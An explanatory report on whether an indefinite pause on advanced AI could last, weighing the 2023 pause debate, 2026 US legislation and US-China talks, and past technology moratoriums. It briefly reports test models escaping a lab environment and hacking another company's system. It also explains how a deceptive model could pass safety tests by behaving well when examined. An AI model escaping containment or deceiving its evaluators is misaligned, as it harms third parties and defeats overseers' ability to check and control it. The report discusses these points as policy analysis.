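# Can a pause on advanced AI last indefinitely, and is a gradual slowdown more likely?

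## What an indefinite pause would be, and who has asked for one

An indefinite pause on artificial intelligence (AI) would halt the training of the most capable AI systems, with no set end date. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to impose one because they expect companies to build machines more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. Opponents doubt that governments could enforce a pause for long, and point to the medicine and wealth that people would go without in the meantime. Others would let development continue more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, brought the argument to the general public in March 2023 with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. By the summer of 2026, senior staff at the AI companies had joined the argument.

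### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It contains hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers start with random weights and then train the model. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text or attempts a task, and a program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the model can write, translate and program. Engineers still cannot tell from the finished weights why the model behaves as it does, which is much of the reason people want to stop development.

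Training runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the total is a simple product:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed reached in practice × seconds of training

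For example, if 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, run at 40% of that rating for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A single chip running at the same rate would need about 2,700 years to perform as many.

A law could stop the largest training runs because a developer who wants results this decade needs thousands of scarce chips, buildings to hold them and a great deal of electricity. Few organisations have these, and inspectors can find all of them. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describe training compute as a good proxy for a model's power, suggest halting runs above some threshold, and note that this would affect only a very small pool of developers. Scott Alexander, in *Pause For Thought* (2023), summarised a debate held that year among people who all thought AI dangerous, and found that they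 more or less agreed on how a pause would work. Governments would ban models that used more training compute than, say, OpenAI's GPT-4, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside the agreement. Smaller models could continue, perhaps under a regulator.

Methods are harder to control because they spread through papers, code and the people who know them. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that let a model reach the same capability with less compute. If methods become twice as efficient, a training run of 10^25 operations achieves what used to take 2 × 10^25, so a fixed legal limit on compute allows increasingly capable models as methods improve.

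A related worry is that progress could jump suddenly when a pause ends, because of the computing power and methods that pile up unused during it. This buildup is called compute overhang. As Alexander explains it, a halt to big training runs doesn't slow the chip makers, so when it lifts, the companies all rush to train on better hardware, and progress that would have come in steps comes all at once.

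### Four things that people call a pause

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to training AI systems above some level of capability or computing power, while other AI work may go on. People use the word both for halts that end, in quite different ways, and for halts that never end.

A fixed-term halt ends on a date set at the start. A conditional halt ends when a requirement, called the exit condition, is met, for instance when a regulator is operating or when scientists can show that a given system is safe. An open-ended halt has neither an end date nor an exit condition, and lasts until the governments behind it change their minds. A permanent pause is never lifted, so advanced AI is never built. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, comes close to supporting a permanent pause. The subtitle of *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023) refers to "choosing not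 to develop" superhuman general-purpose AI, although a later generation could choose again.

The length of a conditional halt depends on its condition. A halt that lasts until a new licensing office is set up may need only two years, but one that lasts until someone proves that a superhuman system will not deceive its makers may outlast everyone now alive. In this report, an indefinite pause is one that has no fixed end date and delays advanced AI by more than ten years, though it need not last forever. Both open-ended and conditional halts can become indefinite pauses.

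Alexander sorted the 2023 proposals by strategy instead. His "simple pause" is the six-month stop. The "surgical pause" is also short, but its supporters would save it until just before AI becomes dangerous and make it about as long as the leading country's head start. If China is two years behind, he says, the pause should last just under two years. A "regulatory pause" is conditional, lasting until governments have built the agencies they need. His "total stop" is closest to an indefinite pause, though he thought even this might buy only a few decades.

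A slowdown, by contrast, means continuing development at a lower speed than developers could reach. In July 2026 the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of runaway AI progress, published a plan for such a slowdown. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the plan's scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040, while the economy roughly doubles every year in the meantime.

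### Barnett's definition and two hard cases

The ten-year threshold comes from Matthew Barnett, who argued against a long pause in the 2023 debate. He was describing legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire, and that have no fixed and predictable expiry date. By advanced AI he meant systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost below $25 per hour of work.

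Suppose a government halts large training runs for six months and then renews the halt twenty times, for a total of ten and a half years. The original law and each renewal had an end date, but nobody could have predicted from any of them when the halt would actually end, so the series has no predictable expiry in Barnett's sense. If the government had announced all twenty renewals at the outset, it would have imposed a fixed-term halt of the same length, which falls outside the definition.

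The ten-year test is less straightforward because Barnett counts the delay to advanced AI, not the length of the halt. Suppose a halt begins in January 2027, when developers are five years from advanced AI, and ends in July 2037. If better chips and methods have meanwhile cut the remaining work to two years, advanced AI arrives in July 2039 instead of January 2032. The halt lasted ten and a half years but delayed advanced AI by only seven and a half, so it does not qualify. The delay could also be longer than the halt, if research teams had scattered and investors had left for good. Since nobody can observe the world without the halt, the length of the delay will always be an estimate. The definition therefore works better for judging an outcome than for classifying a bill when a legislature votes on it.

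The other hard case is a licensing rule that no developer can satisfy. Such a law would let developers train a frontier model only if they first proved that it would be safe. Barnett counted a rule of this kind as a pause if it is strict enough to work as a ban, and he doubted that anyone could meet a demand for strict proof within decades. A licensing law normally has no expiry date, so its effect depends on how long developers keep failing to qualify. If one qualifies after four years, the law has produced a slowdown, but if none does for thirty, it has produced an indefinite pause that no legislature voted for. Alexander notes that Barnett was open to licensing as such. Barnett's wording would also cover a rule that applied only to release, but a company could then keep training stronger models for its own use, so such a rule would not be a pause in the sense used here.

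### Who has asked for what

Five public calls mark out the range of demands.

| Call | Date | Scope | Duration | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, open letter | 22 March 2023 | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", at all labs | "at least 6 months" | No formal test; labs and outside experts to write shared safety protocols meanwhile |
| Yudkowsky, essay in TIME | 29 March 2023 | All large training runs, including those of governments and militaries | "indefinite and worldwide" | No formal test; safety work could take 30 years or more |
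| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Superintelligence and AI that people cannot control | At least 20 years | No single test; stable international oversight, then a science of controllable AI |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Wide agreement among scientists that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support |
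| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | Automated AI development at the frontier | No halt requested | Does not apply |

The letter of March 2023 was the mildest call for a halt, and even its wording leaves the length open. The signers asked for "at least" six months, which sets a minimum but no maximum, and they also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive. In the FAQs, the institute spoke simply of six months. It also stressed that the halt would not affect most AI research or any products already on the market. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly, but no government did. By the time the six months ran out, more than 30,000 people had signed, as the institute reported in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Many of them had wanted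 something stronger. Alexander reports that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find one person to defend a plain six-month stop, and he describes the letter as a compromise that people signed to express support for various stronger positions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than twenty years, thought the letter far too weak. One week after it, he published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which argued that researchers had needed over 60 years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of that day, and that making superhuman AI safe could well take half as long. He added that nobody could learn from a failed first attempt, because everyone would be dead. He wanted governments to shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap over time to offset algorithmic progress. He was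 willing to have a rogue data centre destroyed by airstrike. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since drafted a treaty with related proposals.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), written by staff of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a three-phase programme for policymakers. First, national laws and new institutions would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures, and finally scientists would work out how to build transformative AI under human control. The 20 years are a minimum and the measures would not expire afterwards, so this too is an indefinite pause. The plan would restrict much more than the largest training runs. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists its four safety conditions: no AIs that improve AIs, no AIs able to break out of their environment,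 no "unbounded" AIs, and a cap on general intelligence below the superhuman level. The blogger expected the conditions to be costly and the measures behind them to be unpopular.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* drew the broadest support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signers. They asked for a prohibition that would last until there was broad consensus and strong public support for lifting it, but did not specify how broad, how strong, or who would decide. A government could therefore lift the ban early or keep it for a century and claim to honour the statement either way. Nobody can measure before a training run begins whether it will produce superintelligence, so a law would have to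 forbid something measurable in advance, such as runs above a compute threshold, and a statement asking for that might have drawn fewer signers.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) differs from the other four in who signed it and what they requested. It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and now has 1,386. All are employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI company staff and executives used "pacing" in 2026 to mean a deliberate, coordinated slowdown. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers want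 mechanisms ready for later use and did not ask for a change of speed now. He thinks this allowed people who disagree about how bad the danger is to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives the example of Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. The letter is therefore poor evidence of support for an indefinite pause. It is relevant here mainly because a pause would need largely the same tools, presumably including ways to check what other companies and countries are training.

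The question became practical in 2026 because the companies that would have to stop began to discuss slowing down. The letter's signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That would make recursive self-improvement possible, in which AI systems develop more capable ones, which then do the same. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). On the day the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement on tools for slowing down, and within weeks both companies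 had halted parts of their own training. In their replies to the letter, neither company endorsed a general halt, let alone an indefinite one.

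## Whether governments would impose a pause and keep extending it

No government has halted the training of frontier models, but in 2023 Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause, in the ten-year sense explained above, at between 10% and 50%. He opposed such a pause and warned people who wanted a brief one that they might get a long one.

Barnett saw three ways a pause could last indefinitely. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, out of the kind of fear that surrounds human cloning. They could impose a halt meant to be short and then extend it, much as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a full phase-out. Or they could write rules so strict that nobody could satisfy them, which Barnett thought had more or less happened to new nuclear plants in the United States.

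Barnett did not say how much each route contributed to his estimate. If the three exclude one another, their chances simply add up, but two of them need a second step to succeed as well:

P(indefinite pause) = P(outright ban) + P(short halt) × P(extension, given a short halt) + P(strict rules) × P(nobody qualifies, given strict rules)

The chance of an indefinite pause depends heavily on whether governments begin a short halt, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an outright ban has a 3% chance. A short halt has a 30% chance, and governments would extend it 40% of the time. Strict rules have a 20% chance, and a quarter of the time no developer would qualify for long enough. The total chance of an indefinite pause is 3% + 12% + 5% = 20%. If the chance of a short halt is only 5%, extension contributes 2% instead of 12%, and the total falls to 10%. Someone could therefore accept everything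 Barnett says about extension and still think an indefinite pause unlikely, because governments may never begin one. The restrictions also have to work. If one country bans advanced AI and another builds it two years later, the ban has not caused a ten-year delay.

### Whether fear of AI will make governments act

Barnett expected governments to act because he extrapolated from a recent trend. Before 2022, he wrote, people who worried about AI risk almost never demanded immediate strict regulation, and a year later such demands were common. The main changes were that the models had improved and the public had noticed. He expected more calls for regulation, and more drastic ones, as the models improved further, though he did not claim to know where this would end.

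The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to start the worry about AI, extrapolated from the same events in a similar way. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (Mowshowitz, 2023) quotes an interview in which Bostrom said that if public and official attitudes kept changing at the recent rate for a few more years, the result would be "a kind of permanent ban on AI". Bostrom still thought this unlikely. He feared a stigma so strong that nobody could say anything good about AI, which might then become an orthodoxy that later generations never questioned.

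Governments may have too much to gain from AI to impose a pause and keep extending it. Barnett himself said that a country that broke an international ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen has essentially argued that such incentives make it impossible to prevent advanced AI for very long. Even a government that fears superintelligence may keep developing it, because it may fear a rival's superintelligence more, and stopping alone would give up its lead without removing the danger.

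By late 2026, there was enough evidence to check each half of the extrapolation separately. Public worry has grown, as Barnett expected. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the American midterm elections in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll, presumably the same one, called these a "crucial or major factor". It also reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

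But many of these voters were worried about something other than superintelligence. In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, rising electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A government could respond to all of these worries without stopping any training runs. Someone who votes to keep a data centre out of their town may not mind if it is built in another state. The two poll results show that AI has become a major political issue, but neither measures support for a pause.

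Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, predicted that society would overreact and underreact at the same time. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he said it would take dramatic steps that achieve little and fail to take simple, useful ones.

### The bill in Congress, and the president's veto

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026. The bill contains both a permanent ban and a temporary pause, which are two of Barnett's routes. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

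The permanent ban would cover more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan the disempowerment of humanity. This definition would include a machine that only equalled people at most intellectual work, which is roughly what Barnett meant by advanced AI. If the ban held worldwide for long enough, it would therefore be the most direct route to an indefinite pause. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

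The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The 10,000 chips in the previous section's example would reach it in about 29 days. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, 2026). People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

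Both versions of the bill are still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. The next Congress looks more favourable to a pause. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of her party's agenda on "day 1". William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, also called for a pause on AI development in a campaign focused on opposing local data centres.

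Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that any strict law would still have to survive a veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported a pause, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Democrats also have no agreed plan, and some of their incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

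President Donald Trump has not indicated that he would sign such a law. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The next day, the chief executives of two leading AI companies told the Security Council that they were willing to slow down. Later that month, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The White House Accord of 29 September, between Trump and the AI companies, is voluntary, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. By November he was, if anything, more emphatic. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he told a summit of Pacific leaders,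 according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general.) In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management.

Members of Congress from both parties have been working on milder laws. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its test models, one representative from each party introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill from that month, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. It covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for Sanders's pause.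 On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The two bills treat recursive self-improvement differently. Casar says that his bill with Sanders would ban "AI building AI". Trahan's revision would require companies to disclose it and submit to audits, and even this may go too far for her Republican co-sponsor, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that at the start of December the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law and the states were passing their own.

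### What China and the United States have agreed

An American pause would be easier to defend at home if China joined it, because the prospect of China racing ahead has been one of the main arguments in Washington against sweeping restrictions. Two heads of AI companies have set a similar condition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. A month later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

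In September, the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that their leaders would take this dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

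The main result Bessent described after the meeting was an agreement between Trump and Xi that AI should not take major military actions without human involvement. In the same interview, he said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

China's stated position is more favorable to international rules but offers little support for a halt. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. But he has spent much of the year urging countries to spread AI more widely. In July he encouraged them to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their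 own capabilities, and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Open-source models are hard to reconcile with a strict pause because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computers can keep improving it.

The commitments that each side has described would not limit training, but they may make a later pause easier to negotiate. Two governments that wanted to stop together would need an incident channel and some shared way of testing models. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison holds only if both leaders want limits, and so far Trump has publicly rejected limits.

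Barnett was therefore right about the demand for restrictions, but governments have not responded as they would have to for his argument to hold. A disaster or an election might change this quickly. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and possible candidates for 2028 have already begun publishing AI plans.

### What would keep a short halt going

If a pause began, its length would depend partly on whether the law made it expire by default. A fixed-term pause ends unless supporters win another vote, whereas opponents must act to end a conditional one. Barnett did not discuss this difference, but it supports his case. American legislation can fail at many points, which makes a pause hard to start but would also make a conditional pause hard to end.

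A bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 shows how strong this effect could be. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop the building of data centres until Congress enacts a law "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Either chamber could prolong the moratorium by refusing to pass that law, and a president could do so by vetoing it. The effect is weaker for the pause in the superintelligence bill. That pause ends only when the new department is fully staffed, so Congress could prolong it by withholding the money for salaries.

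Barnett expected governments to keep extending a pause mainly because nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe. Many advocates of a pause worry about a model that hides its intentions and behaves well whenever people examine it. Passing a safety test is weak evidence against this, because a safe model and a sufficiently clever deceptive one would both pass. Researchers would probably have to look inside the model to tell the two apart. Interpretability, the study of how a model's weights produce its behaviour, had no method that could do so conclusively. Barnett therefore doubted that anyone could meet a demand for strict proof within decades.

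But governments can ask for less than proof. They approve new medicines on the evidence of trials, knowing that some will turn out to be harmful. The superintelligence bill would end the temporary pause once the department is running and has written its rules, without requiring anyone to prove a model safe. The department would then decide on each advanced system before release, so officials would have to judge how much evidence is enough each time. Development resumes under supervision if they accept good but incomplete evidence, but if they wait for certainty, the pause continues as a licensing system in which nobody gets a licence, the last of Barnett's three routes. Officials have a reason to be strict, because the public will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster but will rarely notice the benefits lost when they reject one.

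Replying to a reader, Barnett added that people differ in how much risk they will accept, so at any time a large group will say that researchers haven't done enough. This is a serious problem for the Statement on Superintelligence, which would lift its prohibition only after "broad scientific consensus". Such disagreement matters less for a law that leaves the decision to an agency or a legislature, since both regularly act while experts disagree. Barnett expected that if society went ahead, it would be against many people's wishes.

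He also thought compute overhang would make governments afraid to restart. The longer they waited, the bigger the jump in capabilities they would expect, so they might keep renewing the halt.

A government could avoid much of this by lifting the pause in steps. Under the superintelligence bill, for example, the secretary could raise the compute threshold a little at each annual adjustment. Barnett has already argued that a very slow release would have much the same effect as an indefinite pause. Whether he is right depends on the size of the steps. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 operations and advanced AI needs a thousand times as much. If the threshold doubles every year, developers reach that amount in about ten years. If it triples, they need a little over six. Better methods would shorten both periods. Lifting a pause in steps is therefore a good answer to the fear of a jump, but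 it doesn't guarantee a total delay of less than ten years.

Fear can also shorten a pause. One reader told Barnett that as the ability to build advanced AI spread to countries with lax rules, other governments would feel pressed to end their pause to keep up. If a government expects a jump, it will presumably want its own companies to make it first. Barnett replied that he had never called an extension very likely, only somewhat plausible.

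### Who would defend a halt, and who would fight it

The people who start a pause may not be the ones who keep it going. Barnett feared that others would take it over for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs or keeping things as they were. Proof that AI was safe would give these people no reason to lift the pause. A worker who expects AI to take her job, for example, is more threatened by a safe, reliable model than by a faulty one.

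The midterms suggest that such a coalition could exist, since job losses were already a campaign theme in both parties. A pause would also be easier to live with than most bans, because users would keep the products they already had and lose only future ones. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said when he presented his bill. People seldom organise to defend medicines or services that don't exist yet.

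The companies would organise, however, and they have had some success with the current administration. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. But the industry has lost several fights in Congress and the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 the governor of Connecticut signed a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto.

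These defeats are limited evidence about a pause, because none of the laws would have stopped companies from building better models. A pause would threaten their whole future business, so companies and their investors would fight it much harder. Their influence would probably be greatest at the beginning. After several years without new frontier models, some investors would have moved their money elsewhere, some researchers would have changed fields, and the groups that benefited from the pause would have got used to it. Industry lobbying is therefore a better reason to doubt that a pause will start than to expect a long one to end.

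### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, who had written an essay to frame the 2023 debate, told Barnett in the comments that hardly anyone in the debate was making the proposal Barnett attacked. Manheim used "moratorium" to mean a halt that would lead to lasting restrictions on dangerous systems, while developers could build any particular kind of AI that experts had found to be safe. He compared this to a nuclear test ban that still lets scientists run laboratory experiments and so learn to build better power plants. He also thought that governments should now create the power to stop AI development, even if they might never need it, because it would be too late once a system had gone wrong.

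Barnett replied that he did not object to lasting rules against dangerous AI if people knew how to write them. But he said a moratorium ordinarily means that nobody builds the technology until the moratorium ends. Tens of thousands of people had signed the open letter of March 2023, others had explicitly asked for an "indefinite pause", and he thought it fair to take them literally.

Manheim is right that permanent rules need not be a permanent halt. Aviation has had safety rules for generations, and they haven't stopped people from flying. But his own standard would permanently restrict any type of system that is not "pretty rigorously provably safe". If Barnett is right that nobody can supply such a proof for decades, Manheim's rules would also delay advanced AI for decades, whatever he calls them. The disagreement is therefore about how soon researchers will be able to show that a powerful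 system is safe, and how much certainty regulators should demand. If some developers can meet the standard within a few years, Manheim's proposal is a slowdown.

### How likely an indefinite pause is

Others in the debate gave lower probabilities than Barnett, though partly for a different event. Mowshowitz put the chance that humanity overshoots and never builds advanced AI above 1%, and below 10% if such AI is not especially hard to build and civilisation survives for at least a few more decades. His estimate is for a permanent pause, which has to be less likely than a delay of ten years or more. Someone could consistently give an indefinite pause a 20% chance and a permanent one 3%. All these forecasts are personal judgements, not derived from a model or from data on past bans.

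Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought Bostrom was worried about the wrong mistake, because society was "hugely more likely" to do too little about AI than too much. He wondered whether Bostrom thought hardware and software were easy to regulate. Bensinger did not want a permanent pause either. In 2022 he had written that MIRI's leaders would regard never building advanced AI as the worst catastrophe in history. But he expected that even if humanity survived, the future would be messy, and that a society careful enough to avoid disaster might well take far too long to build AI.

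The events of 2026 make 50%, the upper end of Barnett's range, hard to defend. It would mean that the United States and China are as likely as not to reverse their current policies, agree on limits that neither has proposed to the other, and keep those limits in force long enough to cause a ten-year delay. A chance near 10% is easier to believe, because public concern is rising quickly and a conditional halt would be difficult to repeal.

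Much depends on how soon advanced AI would arrive without a pause. Barnett set no deadline for the restrictions to begin, but restrictions can't delay a technology that has already spread. If AI companies are as close to automating their own research as many of their staff believe, governments may have only a few years to impose a pause, and Trump will be president for the next two. If progress is slower, later governments will have more opportunities, but slower progress would probably frighten fewer voters.

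## How long past bans on technologies lasted

Barnett based his forecast partly on history. He divided past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that later became indefinite bans. The first group included the 1974 halt to some genetic engineering and the 2014 American pause on funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He put nuclear tests, human cloning and the editing of inheritable human genes in the second. If bans either end quickly or become indefinite, a pause on AI that survives its first few years could last for generations. The seven cases below, five of which Barnett mentioned, don't divide so clearly into these two groups.

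### Two pauses in biology

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with it, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from cancer-causing viruses. They feared that the altered bacteria would escape and infect people. The halt was voluntary, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. It was meant to last until scientists had assessed the danger.

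In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could resume under precautions matched to the risk, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into rules for its grant holders in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. It relaxed the rules within a few years, as experiments accumulated without causing an outbreak. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It later extended the halt, and lifted it in February 1977 after a panel of residents had asked for extra safeguards.

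On 17 October 2014, after safety incidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities) that could make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* describes the pause as "supposed to be" temporary, but it had no end date and was to last while officials weighed the risks and benefits. It ended after three years and two months, on 19 December 2017, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, and officials introduced a review of each risky proposal before funding. The pause was never complete. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that Francis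 Collins, who then ran NIH, said the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout.

The restriction then came back in a stronger form. In May 2025 an order from President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. Proposals that might fall under the ban go to an independent panel. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. It does not cover most purely computational work, and it does not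 cover privately funded experiments because banning those would take a new law.

The suspension continued even after the new policy was issued. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that officials had flagged would stay paused until the agencies had issued detailed rules and set up the review panel. The policy allowed the agencies 180 days to issue those rules, although NIH's notice gives 120. The temporary AI pause in Sanders's bill has almost the same exit condition. The 2025 suspension illustrates how such a condition can lengthen a halt without anyone voting to extend it.

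### Nuclear tests

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year, starting on 31 October. He would renew the suspension each year if the Soviet Union also stopped and the two sides made progress on inspections. Britain joined, and the Soviet Union stopped too after setting off two more bombs in the first days of November. There was no treaty, so each government could resume at any time. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but it still did not test.

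The moratorium lasted 34 months. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, days after announcing that it would, and in the following weeks it exploded the most powerful bomb in history. Soviet scientists had been preparing for the tests since at least July. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came two years after the moratorium collapsed and covered less, though Barnett describes it as the moratorium written into law. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground because governments could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Tests in the open air were easier to detect, since fallout drifting across borders revealed them. Public fear of fallout had also made atmospheric tests the most unpopular kind.

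The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted more than 60 years without doing much to stop weapons development. About three quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests to date were underground, which the treaty allows, and the United States conducted most of its tests after signing. France and China never joined and tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

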